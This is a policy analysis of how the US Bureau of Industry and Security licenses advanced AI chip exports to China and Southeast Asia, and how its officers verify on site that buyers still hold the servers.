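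The strongest evidence concerns what chips a shipment contains, which matters least to diversion. The laboratory certifies that they are H200s and not something faster. It must have its headquarters in the United States, hold no financial stake in any party to the deal and choose its own sample of the chips. No independent party has to examine the buyer this way. The buyer describes how it screens its customers, and the exporter passes the description on.

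BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications, by any method it thinks appropriate. Pre-license checks would be an obvious method, but the rule does not require one for any application. The number of visits alone would not have been an obstacle to requiring them. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, so one visit for each would have added roughly 5% to the 1,840 checks it made in fiscal 2025. However, some applications name several companies, which could require more visits, and visits in China need the Chinese government's cooperation.

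The testing requirement also creates an American export record that specialists can search. Contract manufacturers usually make these chips in Taiwan, and the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a licensed H200 has to enter the United States for testing before it goes to China.

### Two senators object to executives' assurances

On March 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop relying on this kind of paperwork. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), followed the indictment of three people linked to the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. They concluded that BIS could no longer base licenses on assurances from executives "who have a financial stake in the outcome".

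They asked Lutnick to pause and review all active licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China or to intermediaries in Southeast Asia. They wrote that BIS should not renew any of these licenses until it had verified the end users independently and in person. They wanted future applications for sales to Southeast Asian intermediaries to include binding commitments that outsiders can audit, and they wanted the buyer to lose its license automatically if a breach was proven. They also wanted Commerce to find out whether Nvidia's leaders had misled officials.

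In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. He argued that a Grace Blackwell system, at nearly two tons, is too heavy to carry off in a backpack, and that buyers police themselves because they want to keep buying from Nvidia.

The argument about weight is weak, because smugglers can hire freight companies and an ordinary eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms. The argument about incentives is better. It probably holds for large cloud companies, which will also need Nvidia's next chip, but it fails for a front company that plans to buy once.

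Some of the senators' evidence was also weaker than they suggested. They cited a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's imports of graphics processors in a single year, but a boom in legitimate data centers would increase imports too. They also cited reports of Chinese engineers arriving in Malaysia with hard drives. Engineers bring data to servers that stay in place, so this suggests the use of computing power abroad rather than chip smuggling. Their best argument was that if Nvidia could not tell that customers outside China were allegedly sending servers there, it was unlikely to be able to control what happened to chips it shipped to China directly.

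A pause on licenses also would not have covered many of the sales that worried them, because those sales were to Southeast Asian companies that did not yet need a license.

Commerce did not adopt the general pause. BIS approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China from December 2025 through May 2026, continuing until about two months after the letter, according to license records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The small quantity is somewhat reassuring about the harm done so far, but it does not address the senators' complaint about how BIS judges buyers.

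### The empty office in Beijing

In 2026, Commerce cleared New Matrix, a Chinese firm, to assemble H200 chips into servers. New York Times reporters visited its listed address, in an industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing, and found a bare shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and two people at the park's management agency had no record of it, according to *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the Business Times' republication of the investigation.

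New Matrix was 17 months old when the story appeared in November 2026. Chinese corporate records tie its owners to a private equity fund that the US government blacklisted in 2024. Two analysts who studied the records said they believed New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with that fund. The US government has not announced any such finding.

As at New Matrix, the reporters found an empty office at a second approved company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told them she doubted whether either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure buyers followed the license terms.

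A company with an empty office may still be real, because companies in China often register at one address and work at another. The reporters also visited some time after the approval, so New Matrix may have moved or may not yet have moved in. But a company that assembles servers needs a workshop, testing equipment and technicians somewhere, and BIS should have known where they were before approving it.

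A pre-license visit would have suited this question well, and distance was no obstacle because BIS has officers in Beijing. An officer who found what the reporters found could not have rated the company favorably without an explanation. If BIS approved New Matrix from documents alone, the case shows how little documents can reveal about whether a buyer exists, but the approval is harder to defend if an officer did visit.

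The exporter must certify that no party to the deal is on the Entity List, the public list of foreign parties to which exports of specified goods require a license. A company can have ties to a listed fund without being on the list itself, so an exporter could have truthfully given this certification for a company that deserved a much closer look. In September 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but two months later it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

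The Defense Department added some of the approved buyers to its list of alleged Chinese military companies only after they had their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being on that list does not by itself bar a company from receiving a US export license, and the EAR define "military end user" separately. Commerce can therefore approve a company that the Pentagon considers part of China's military-industrial system without breaking its own rules. Tencent, with 150,000 approved chips, and Alibaba, with 75,000, are both on the 2026 list.

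BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish details of the applications for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports total requests for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000, or about 26%. The committee also says that Nvidia proposed to use intermediaries that the committee describes as "possible chip-smuggling fronts," but an intermediary named in an application may never have handled a chip.

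The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc reported in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, they help explain why a reviewer might have hesitated to request a visit that would pause the review for weeks.

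Few of the approved chips seem to have reached their buyers. The released records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", and Stanciuc describes H200s piling up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld its permission. Nvidia said in mid-November that it had stopped selling licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. BIS therefore still has time to visit approved buyers before any large deliveries. If a buyer turns out to be a front, BIS can suspend or revoke the license, which is far easier than recovering servers after delivery.

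### The November 2026 rule: licenses for five more countries

The interim final rule of November 19, 2026 covers sales that a pause on licenses would have missed. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Commerce can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the president's national security adviser. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment, and BIS may still change the details.

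The important change for end-use checks is that BIS now receives an application before many of these sales. It can therefore send an officer to visit the buyer while it can still refuse the license, though the rule does not require such a visit.

Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded if the seller reports the transaction. There is a reasonable case for this, because an American cloud company has assets and managers within reach of US courts, and requiring a license for each of its data centers in Malaysia would add many applications from buyers that are unlikely to smuggle. But the exclusion also gives smugglers a reason to set up something that looks like an American head office. BIS would have to detect this from sellers' reports or a visit after delivery, because there would be no license application to prompt an earlier visit.

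The rule also covers rented computing power, which the old end-user forms handle badly. A seller needs a license if it knows that a data center, in any country, will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add up the computing power of data centers they have linked to work as one. Each H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If the Johor operator filled its 100 servers with H200s and rented all of them to a Chinese company, it would slightly exceed the threshold.

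An operator that later crosses the threshold needs a license at that point, even if its original purchase was lawful. Data centers already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to keep serving those customers. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social networks show their users.

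This makes the officer's questions about customers much more important. Two data halls in Johor with the same servers and power supply can now have different legal positions because of who rents the machines. An officer can count racks on a walk-through, but has to identify the tenants from contracts, billing records and ownership registers. A customer can also rent through a subsidiary or reseller whose name doesn't reveal a Chinese parent.

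The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS has to process the applications, and it is still uncertain how many will come from the five countries. If there were 200 a year and BIS visited each buyer once before deciding, the visits would exceed the average yearly workload of a full-time export control officer, not counting return visits to check that the servers had arrived.

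## Getting the host government's permission to visit

BIS can't give its officers the right to enter a data center in Johor or Beijing, no matter how many it hires or how well it chooses targets. The Export Control Reform Act determines only what US law allows. Under international law, officials need a host country's consent to use official powers there. Host countries don't normally let American export officers search anyone, so an officer who is refused entry to a warehouse in Malaysia has to leave.

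A visit can go ahead only if the host government approves or at least tolerates it and the buyer lets the officer in.

BIS can make a post-shipment verification a condition of the license, so a buyer that refuses the visit risks losing the license and any future ones. This puts pressure on the buyer but doesn't replace the host government's consent. The condition also has little effect if nobody follows it up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* (2006) identified five licenses for China that required a post-shipment verification, and BIS had not carried out any of the five.

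BIS has also tried to get buyers to consent to visits in advance. *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls for the People's Republic of China* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) proposed a program for "validated end-users", vetted foreign companies that could receive specified goods without a separate license for each sale. These companies would have to agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and BIS could remove them if they broke the program's terms. The program suits a large manufacturer that wants years of easy supply, but a front company would have no reason to apply.

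### How much warning the buyer gets

A buyer almost always knows an officer is coming, because BIS notifies the host government, the company or both, and the officer then agrees on a date through the US embassy. BIS does not publish a standard notice period. Since 2022, its policy has been to start penalizing a company if the host government delays a check for 60 days, so a buyer could have up to two months' warning of a visit without triggering penalties.

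The buyer may also hear about the check from the exporter. Specialists ask the exporter for shipping papers before the visit, and a salesperson there may well mention the request to a good customer.

Some advance notice is reasonable because a data center has locked halls and confidential customers, and the officer needs to meet someone who can open the racks and produce the contracts. Notice does little harm when the officer is checking whether a site has a megawatt of electricity, since nobody can install that in a few weeks. It does much more harm when the officer is checking whether 100 servers are still there, because a buyer that has lent or sold some of them could bring them back for the day, borrow others or, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, set up dummy servers.

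### When no visit takes place

A check can fail for several reasons, which reflect very differently on the buyer. The table draws on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) and on the inspector general's audits.

| What goes wrong | What it suggests about the buyer |
|---|---|
| The host government ignores the request or won't set a date | Very little, since the buyer may be willing |
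| The company refuses or doesn't reply | A warning sign, though it may only be protecting its customers' secrets |
| Nobody can find the company at its address, by phone or by email | It may be a front, or it may have moved |
| The company meets the officer but can't produce the goods or papers showing where they went | Possible diversion |
| BIS never makes the visit | Nothing |

The reasons can overlap. In one check that the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General examined for its May 2026 audit, the supposed final recipient, a company in Hong Kong, did not answer the request and had no premises there.

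People outside the government usually can't tell which of these happened. The Unverified List gives a company's name and address but not why BIS could not confirm that the company was legitimate. When BIS added 31 Chinese parties in October 2022, it gave the same general explanation for all of them, that it could not complete the checks for reasons outside the US government's control. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of how often foreign governments refuse checks.

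BIS itself is responsible for some of the missing visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong over five years. Officers never carried out 23 of them, and BIS managers did not know until the auditors told them. The auditors blamed weak supervision and a case system that could not send reminders. The public version of the audit omits the kinds of goods involved, but they were worth $1.75 million in total, enough for only a handful of AI servers.

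### China and the 2004 understanding

In China, the main obstacle is getting the commerce ministry's consent. In October 2003, Kenneth Juster, then head of BIS, complained that much more progress was needed to establish an effective system for visits, although the Commerce Department routinely made them in more than 85 other countries. He warned that without progress the United States would license fewer exports to certain Chinese companies, according to USINFO (2003), a State Department news service.

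In April 2004, Juster and a Chinese vice minister of commerce exchanged letters setting out an end-use visit understanding. It established procedures for visits and a way for the two governments to discuss problems, according to *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a US summary of the trade talks where the understanding was concluded. That October, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), Juster told reporters that US teams were making visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversion. He also said BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it access, but not for those that made access too difficult.

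In 2006, BIS proposed requiring the Chinese ministry's end-user certificate for every licensed export worth more than $5,000, partly because it expected this to help it conduct checks. The final rule set the threshold at $50,000 for most goods, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2007). The certificate probably helps a little, since a ministry that has certified a buyer cannot easily claim not to know who the buyer is.

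In December 2023, the House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that under the understanding, checks in China need the government's approval and must take place within 180 days of shipment, while officers in other countries can often make them for up to five years, according to Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach*. The committee also found that the understanding allowed only one full-time export control officer in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. BIS now lists two positions in Beijing, so the limit may have changed. The committee wanted Commerce to renegotiate the understanding or restrict exports to China further.

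The 180-day limit is a serious problem for AI accelerators, which remain valuable for years. If the ministry takes 60 days to arrange a visit, BIS has to request it within 120 days of shipment, but many of the specialists' searches look back a year or more. A buyer could keep its servers in place for 180 days and sell them once the period for a check has ended.

China's commerce ministry has generally responded to US blacklistings by accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. These accusations are more about the lists than the visits, which the ministry accepted in 2004. The terms of the understanding suggest that its main concern about visits is sovereignty, and that it wants to decide when foreign officials inspect Chinese companies and to stop them from coming back indefinitely. BIS responds that if it can't check a company in time, it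 can't rule out diversion, whoever is to blame for the delay.

### The two 60-day clocks

By 2022 the arrangement had largely broken down. On October 7, the day BIS issued its first controls on AI chips, it announced a policy on governments that prevent checks. Matthew Axelrod, then the assistant secretary for export enforcement, set out the policy in a memorandum.

The policy has two stages, according to JD Supra. If a check has not taken place within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. If the host government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from most American goods. If BIS requested a visit on March 1 and the Chinese ministry did nothing, BIS could start the first process at the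 end of April and the second at the end of June at the earliest.

For companies already on the Unverified List, the second deadline ran from the day of the memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. That gave them and the Chinese ministry until about December 6. On the day of the memorandum, BIS also added 31 companies and institutions to the list, including Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, and ShanghaiTech University.

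BIS also had to change its rules, because the Entity List was meant for parties involved in harmful activities or at risk of becoming involved. The amended rule lets BIS list a company that is at significant risk of involvement because of "circumstances that may be outside of its own control", including a government's sustained refusal to cooperate.

The policy can hurt an honest company, which can lose its American suppliers because of its government's decision. This pressure is intentional. BIS can't punish the commerce ministry directly, so it gives companies that depend on American goods a strong reason to lobby the ministry to allow a visit. Like the penalties for false statements, the threat has little effect on a front company that already has its servers.

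### Did the policy open the door?

Checks in China resumed on a large scale after the policy change. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks* describes written testimony that Kevin Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, gave to a Senate subcommittee in January 2024. He said that China had not allowed a check "in over two years" before the policy, and that BIS had completed more than 130 in the year after it. An average officer makes about that many checks in a year. In one early batch, BIS removed 27 parties from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*.

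The June 2026 audit has more recent figures, though they combine China with Hong Kong and count the post-shipment verifications that BIS selected, including some it never carried out.

| Fiscal year | Post-shipment verifications selected, China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The policy began in the first week of fiscal 2023, and the number of visits almost quadrupled that year. It fell by about a quarter the next year but was still roughly twice its level before the policy. The figures can't show whether China became less cooperative in 2024 or BIS asked for fewer visits. A law signed by President Trump requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on license applications and end-use checks involving parties on certain restricted lists, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing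 Information to Congress*. Those reports should eventually give Congress a clearer picture of some cases.

The timing is good evidence for the policy, but the easing of China's pandemic controls could also explain why checks resumed. Strict controls were in place for almost the whole period without checks, and China lifted most of them within about three months of the announcement. Lockdowns and quarantine rules would have made visits difficult even with a willing ministry. But BIS officials were already reporting better cooperation in early December 2022, before China reopened its borders, so the end of the controls probably doesn't fully explain the change.

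Kurland's account may also make the change seem more abrupt than it was. On the day BIS announced the policy, it removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them. Verification normally involves a visit, so BIS had probably regained some access before either of the policy's time limits began.

Russia's government didn't give in, and Kurland testified that BIS moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. But the United States had already cut off most high-technology trade with Russia, so the Russian government had little to gain by cooperating. The threat is likely to work best on a country whose companies still buy a lot from the United States. China was in that position in 2022, but its companies have less to lose as they replace American suppliers.

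BIS is less certain to carry out the threat against a large Chinese company today. Officials have already suspended the Entity List's ownership rule to keep a trade truce with Beijing, and they may not want to blacklist a major company over a late inspection.

### What an arranged visit is worth

The House committee's main criticism was that BIS can't carry out meaningful checks in China under these conditions. For example, the 2004 visits found no diversion, which may mean that all the buyers were honest. But the result would have been the same if the ministry had delayed awkward visits or if buyers had used the notice to prepare, and Juster's remarks don't rule out either possibility.

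The 2022 policy makes it harder for the ministry to block visits selectively, because the deadlines apply to each company separately. If the ministry allowed 130 easy visits but blocked one to a sensitive laboratory, that laboratory could still end up on the Entity List. The policy does much less to stop buyers from preparing for a visit. The ministry can take seven weeks to arrange one without triggering a penalty, and the buyer can use all of that time to get ready.

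Arranged visits are still worth making. They can expose a company with no premises, staff or electricity, and they force a dishonest buyer to spend money on a deception that someone may later reveal. But they are weak evidence that all the servers stay in place when no visitor is expected. A short-notice visit would be much stronger evidence, but the understanding with China doesn't appear to give BIS the right to make one.

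BIS could get more from the visits it is allowed by splitting large orders, which would apply Juster's bargain to a single license. It could license a first batch of servers, inspect it on arrival and again some months later, and release the next batch only if the first was still there. The buyer and the ministry would then both have a reason to agree to an early inspection date.

### Licensed AI chips in China in 2026

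No 2026 check on licensed AI accelerators in mainland China appears to have become public. The simplest explanation is that so few of the approved H200s have arrived that there has been very little to check. In February, Nvidia said it had a license to ship a small number of H200s, subject to inspection in the United States and a 25% duty, but it was unclear whether Beijing would let them in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026).

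If deliveries pick up, BIS will depend on Beijing to admit both the chips and the inspectors. The January 2026 rule requires buyers to describe their security and their customers, but it doesn't give US officers a right of entry. If the 180-day limit also applies to H200s, BIS would need to schedule visits almost as soon as the servers arrive.

Checks before delivery need Chinese consent too. To make an official check of New Matrix's empty office, BIS would have needed the Chinese government to agree to the visit and its date, but the New York Times reporters did not. BIS can do some of the same work without a formal visit by searching corporate records and looking at photographs of the building. It should probably do this for every Chinese applicant before asking the ministry for anything.

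### Hong Kong, Taiwan, Southeast Asia and the Emirates

Much less is publicly known about access elsewhere in Asia and in the Gulf. In 2004, Juster named Hong Kong, Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates among the shipping hubs whose authorities were working with BIS against illegal trade. His list is old, and he had diplomatic reasons to be generous. Still, none of the six is known to have blocked checks as mainland China did before October 2022. Smaller disputes could easily go unnoticed, because BIS doesn't publish refusals by country.

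US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but BIS has its own officer there and seems to have kept working while the mainland was closed to checks. BIS selected 84 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2021. If Kurland is right that the mainland allowed none, those that officers completed that year must have been in Hong Kong. However, access has not guaranteed useful checks. The 2006 audit found that officers in Hong Kong had checked goods that could have gone on to mainland China without a license, which left fewer checks for goods that needed one.

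Hong Kong's government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those that other countries impose on their own. Singapore has likewise said it isn't obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it objects to companies using Singapore to get around them. In either place, a US officer may be able to visit a warehouse, but local officials won't necessarily treat a breach of US rules as a breach of their own.

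Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. This gives Malaysian customs officers legal grounds to stop a server at the port, which US officers cannot do. But the permit applies when chips cross the border, so it doesn't help much if a buyer sells its servers to another company in Malaysia or rents them to one in China.

BIS has resident officers in Taipei and Dubai, but anyone checking a data center in Thailand has to fly in. An officer who lives nearby can get to know local officials and return to a site without organizing a new trip. In all six places, BIS would also benefit from bringing a local export control official, who may have legal powers to demand records or enter a building and can monitor the site after the BIS officer leaves.

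In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system. BIS could also put foreign companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List. A government that wants to keep its supply of AI chips now has a good reason to let officers in, but also to hope they find nothing, since a confirmed diversion could become evidence that it tolerated evasion. BIS could reduce this conflict by promising to treat diversions that a government helps to uncover as a sign of cooperation.

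## The visit after delivery: confirming the accelerators are there

Once the host government and the buyer have agreed to a visit, the officer must check whether the servers in the building are the ones listed on the paperwork. An officer who does three checks a week has little more than a day and a half for each, including travel and the report.

The most detailed public account of what officers should look for is more than twenty years old. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a later review by the General Accounting Office, describes Commerce Department guidelines that made a visit to the company mandatory. Officials had to determine:

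- whether the goods were at the facility
- whether they could account for the entire shipment
- whether the company was using the equipment as stated in the license
- whether there were signs of impropriety
- whether the company's answers were evasive

The officer has to settle all this by looking, counting and asking questions, without any power to search.

### The papers to gather beforehand

According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, the specialist tries to get the exporter's documents before the officer travels, although BIS does not require this. Each document on the auditors' list is useful for a different comparison.

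| Paper | What the officer can compare with the site |
|---|---|
| License, with its conditions | Who may have the servers, where and for what purpose |
| Export record | The declared quantity, value and destination |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | The number of packages, their weight and where the carrier took them |
| Invoice or purchase order | The models, the price and the buyer |
| Product description, with pictures if possible | What the right server looks like |

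Before leaving, the officer can compare the weight on the waybills with the expected weight of the servers. The 100 servers in the Johor example weigh about 130 kilograms each, or about 13 tonnes in total without packaging. If the waybills add up to eight tonnes, some of the servers were never in the shipment.

The auditors' list leaves out the most useful document, a list of serial numbers. Without one, an officer can confirm that a site has 100 servers, but not that they are the 100 servers the exporter sold. For one class of high-performance computers, BIS already requires the exporter to report each shipment by the end of the following month, with model and serial numbers, the waybill number and the end user's contact details. A similar report for every exported AI server would cost sellers little, because manufacturers normally track serial numbers for warranties.

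The list should come from the manufacturer, because a buyer that has sold some of its servers could write a list of only the ones it still has.

### Walking the site

The officer first has to choose the right site to visit. The International Trade Administration says officials may visit a consignee or another party to the deal instead of the end user, so a visit to a distributor can count as a check. In the Johor example, the distributor in Singapore could show the officer an invoice and a delivery receipt but not the servers.

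Officials used to give favorable ratings often without seeing the exported item. GAO reviewed 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal 2000 to 2002 in countries such as China, India and Russia. Officials had made 104 of them at the importer's office instead of the end user's, and rated 57 of those favorable. Across all 428 checks, they gave 62 favorable ratings, about one in six, without seeing the item. In one case, a Russian company had imported thermal cameras for demonstrations, and the agents accepted its word when all but one were out in the field.

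Those figures are too old to show how officers work today. But a buyer has fewer excuses for missing AI servers than for missing portable cameras, since servers are heavy and normally stay in one rack for years. If a manager says that 40 servers are out on loan, the officer should ask for the address and try to see them.

At the data center, the officer would first count the servers rack by rack and compare the total with the invoice. The officer would then pick serial numbers from the manufacturer's list and ask the staff to show those machines. If 40 of the 100 servers are gone, the officer will soon pick one that the staff can't produce. Picking serial numbers from the servers on the floor could miss the problem, because the ones that remain may all be genuine.

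Electricity use gives a rough independent check. A hundred busy H200 servers need a megawatt. A meter reading of 300 kilowatts doesn't prove that any are missing, because idle servers use much less power, but the operator should be able to explain why such expensive machines are idle.

### Questions, photographs and the trip report

The officer should speak to the technicians as well as the managers, because people who work with the servers every day know details that are hard to invent at short notice. The officer can ask them about breakdowns. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, estimates that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 accelerators fail each year in heavy use. At that rate, a site with 800 accelerators would replace about 40 a year. If a technician can't remember replacing any, or can't name the company that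 repairs them, the servers may not be running.

Checking the license conditions requires separate questions, such as who rents the machines and whether any have moved. GAO visited or interviewed 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia after US officials had checked them. Nine said the officials had neither asked about the license conditions nor tried to verify them, and only five had a copy. Some Indian companies thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale. An officer who brings a copy and goes through it with the manager can at least make sure the company knows what the conditions are.

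Photographs let people who weren't there see what the officer saw. The most useful ones show the whole row of racks, the serial labels on the sampled servers, and anything that looked wrong. A data center with confidential customers may refuse photographs. If it does, the officer should write down the serial numbers and record the refusal.

After the visit, the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The supervisor often has little other evidence to review. Of the 157 files that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined for its May 2026 audit, 111 lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later found documents for 79 of the 111, some stored outside the case system. For seven checks, they found no documents, including the trip report.

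BIS guidance requires a trip summary in the file but does not explicitly require the photographs or shipping papers, so the summary's wording matters. "The servers were present" could mean that the officer matched 59 serial numbers or that a manager pointed at a stack of boxes. A good summary gives the number of servers the officer counted, the number whose labels the officer read and the number that somebody opened, and keeps these separate from what the staff said.

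### Six tests, from weakest to strongest

The table ranks the tests an officer could use on a server. The times are rough estimates for one server and don't include travel.

| Test | What a pass establishes | Time and access | Documented BIS practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting boxes or cases | The right number of objects is on site | Seconds; entry to the building | Yes |
| Reading outside labels | The labels match the manufacturer's list | One or two minutes; longer if the server is still boxed | Yes |
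| Opening the case | There are server parts inside | 15 to 30 minutes; the owner's consent, a technician and usually a shutdown | No, but possible |
| Matching serial numbers on the boards | The boards appear to be the ones the factory installed | Another 5 to 10 minutes; the factory's parts list | No, but possible |
| Powering the server on | The machine works and appears to have the declared chips | 10 to 20 minutes, or almost none if it is already running; power and cooling | No, but possible |
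| Reading the chip's identity electronically | A particular genuine chip is there | A few minutes on a running server; administrator access and the chipmaker's records | No, only proposed |

A step is "documented" here if a public source describes officers taking it or BIS telling them to. The old guidelines required officials to account for the whole shipment, which implies a count. GAO described a check as inconclusive when the manufacturer's serial number did not match the item at the site. Individual officers may well have opened servers or watched them run, but the public audits do not describe either as routine.

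Counting the servers is worth doing because it takes so little effort. A count will catch a buyer that has sold its servers without replacing them, but not if the buyer has put something else in their place.

Labels are better evidence, but they can be moved from one machine to another. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant and a broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto dummy servers before a Commerce inspection, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. One of the three defendants has since pleaded guilty and another denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). An officer who compared the dummies' labels with a perfect list of serial numbers could have found that every one matched.

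Opening the case exposes empty shells and a subtler kind of diversion particular to AI servers. In a typical eight-accelerator server, all eight chips sit on one large board that a technician can remove, and they account for most of the server's price. A buyer could sell the board and leave the original case in the rack with its genuine label, so that the server count and the outside serial number would still be correct.

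The officer would have to know what the inside should look like. Large metal heat sinks cover the accelerators, so the officer can't read the markings on the chips even with the lid off. The officer can compare the layout with the manufacturer's photographs and check the serial numbers on the boards against the factory's parts list, but a careful forger can copy those numbers too.

Lack of training could be a problem. GAO surveyed the special agents who had taken part in these visits, and more than three-quarters of those who replied said they had received no training in electronics. About two-thirds nevertheless said it was easy to assess compliance for digital computers. They were probably right about ordinary computers, whose license conditions might concern only location and use. Telling an H200 board from an older one that looks similar takes more specialized knowledge. In February 2003,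 engineers from the Defense and Commerce departments spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools and then inspected them in China. BIS could similarly send an engineer with the officer to large AI sites.

Forgery is much harder if the server has to be turned on. Software on the machine can list its accelerators by model, but a dishonest operator could alter it. A short calculation with a known answer is harder to fake. If the server completes it at the speed of eight H200s and draws about the right amount of power, it very probably contains eight H200s or something close to them. In a working data center the servers are already on, so the test mainly takes up a few minutes of a customer's computing time.

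Electronic identification is the strongest of the six. Nvidia's recent data center chips contain a secret key. The officer's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the officer checks the signature against Nvidia's records to confirm that it came from a genuine chip with a particular identity. A smuggler can't pass this test by copying a sticker. The officer still has to make sure, for example by unplugging the outside connection, that the reply comes from the server in the room and not from one connected over a network. Chipmakers may also be able to run such checks remotely and continuously.

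BIS would also need to know which chips each buyer is supposed to have. A proposal published in the newsletter ChinaTalk would have sellers register every controlled chip with BIS under the unique identity it receives at the factory, with random checks that the registered owners still have their chips. According to the proposal, BIS has done this before with larger equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips.

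In 2023, CNAS estimated the cost of a version of this idea in which owners would mail chips to a US office to save money, although it called on-site inspection the "gold standard". It estimated that confirming one chip's identity and looking for tampering would take staff less than 10 minutes and cost about $50 in staff time. The camera and scanner would cost about $10,000 together. At 10 minutes a chip, testing one accelerator in each of 59 servers would take about 10 hours, and testing all eight in each would take nearly 80.

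Removing a chip interrupts the customer's work. CNAS argued that the disruption would be small, because its scheme would remove only one chip in 2,000 each year and data centers already replace far more because of breakdowns. This is convincing for a large operator with spare parts. For a small operator, reading the chip's identity while the server runs would be quicker and less disruptive.

### Servers that are still in boxes

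Many buyers order accelerators before their data center is ready, because chips and grid connections can both take months to arrive. An officer may therefore find the servers on pallets in a warehouse. This can be legitimate, but it rules out the best tests. The officer can't see the servers run, because the warehouse lacks the megawatt of power and the cooling they need, and there are no technicians or customers to ask what the servers are used for. Even to read the serial number on a case, someone has to unpack a heavy machine.

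Smugglers have good reason to prefer warehouses too, because the machines are already packed for shipping and nobody notices if they leave. AI servers are also usually sold whole, so a reseller needs no workshop and can ship them in the original cartons or plain ones. At $300,000 each, 105 servers are worth more than $30 million, and they would fit in about six shipping containers.

The officer should ask where the servers will go and when. A real project has a lease, a construction contract and a date from the electricity company. Documents from the buyer are not enough, so the officer can call the landlord and the electricity company to confirm them. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes an allegation that a Supermicro manager helped produce false leases to suggest that a buyer had enough data center space for its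 orders.

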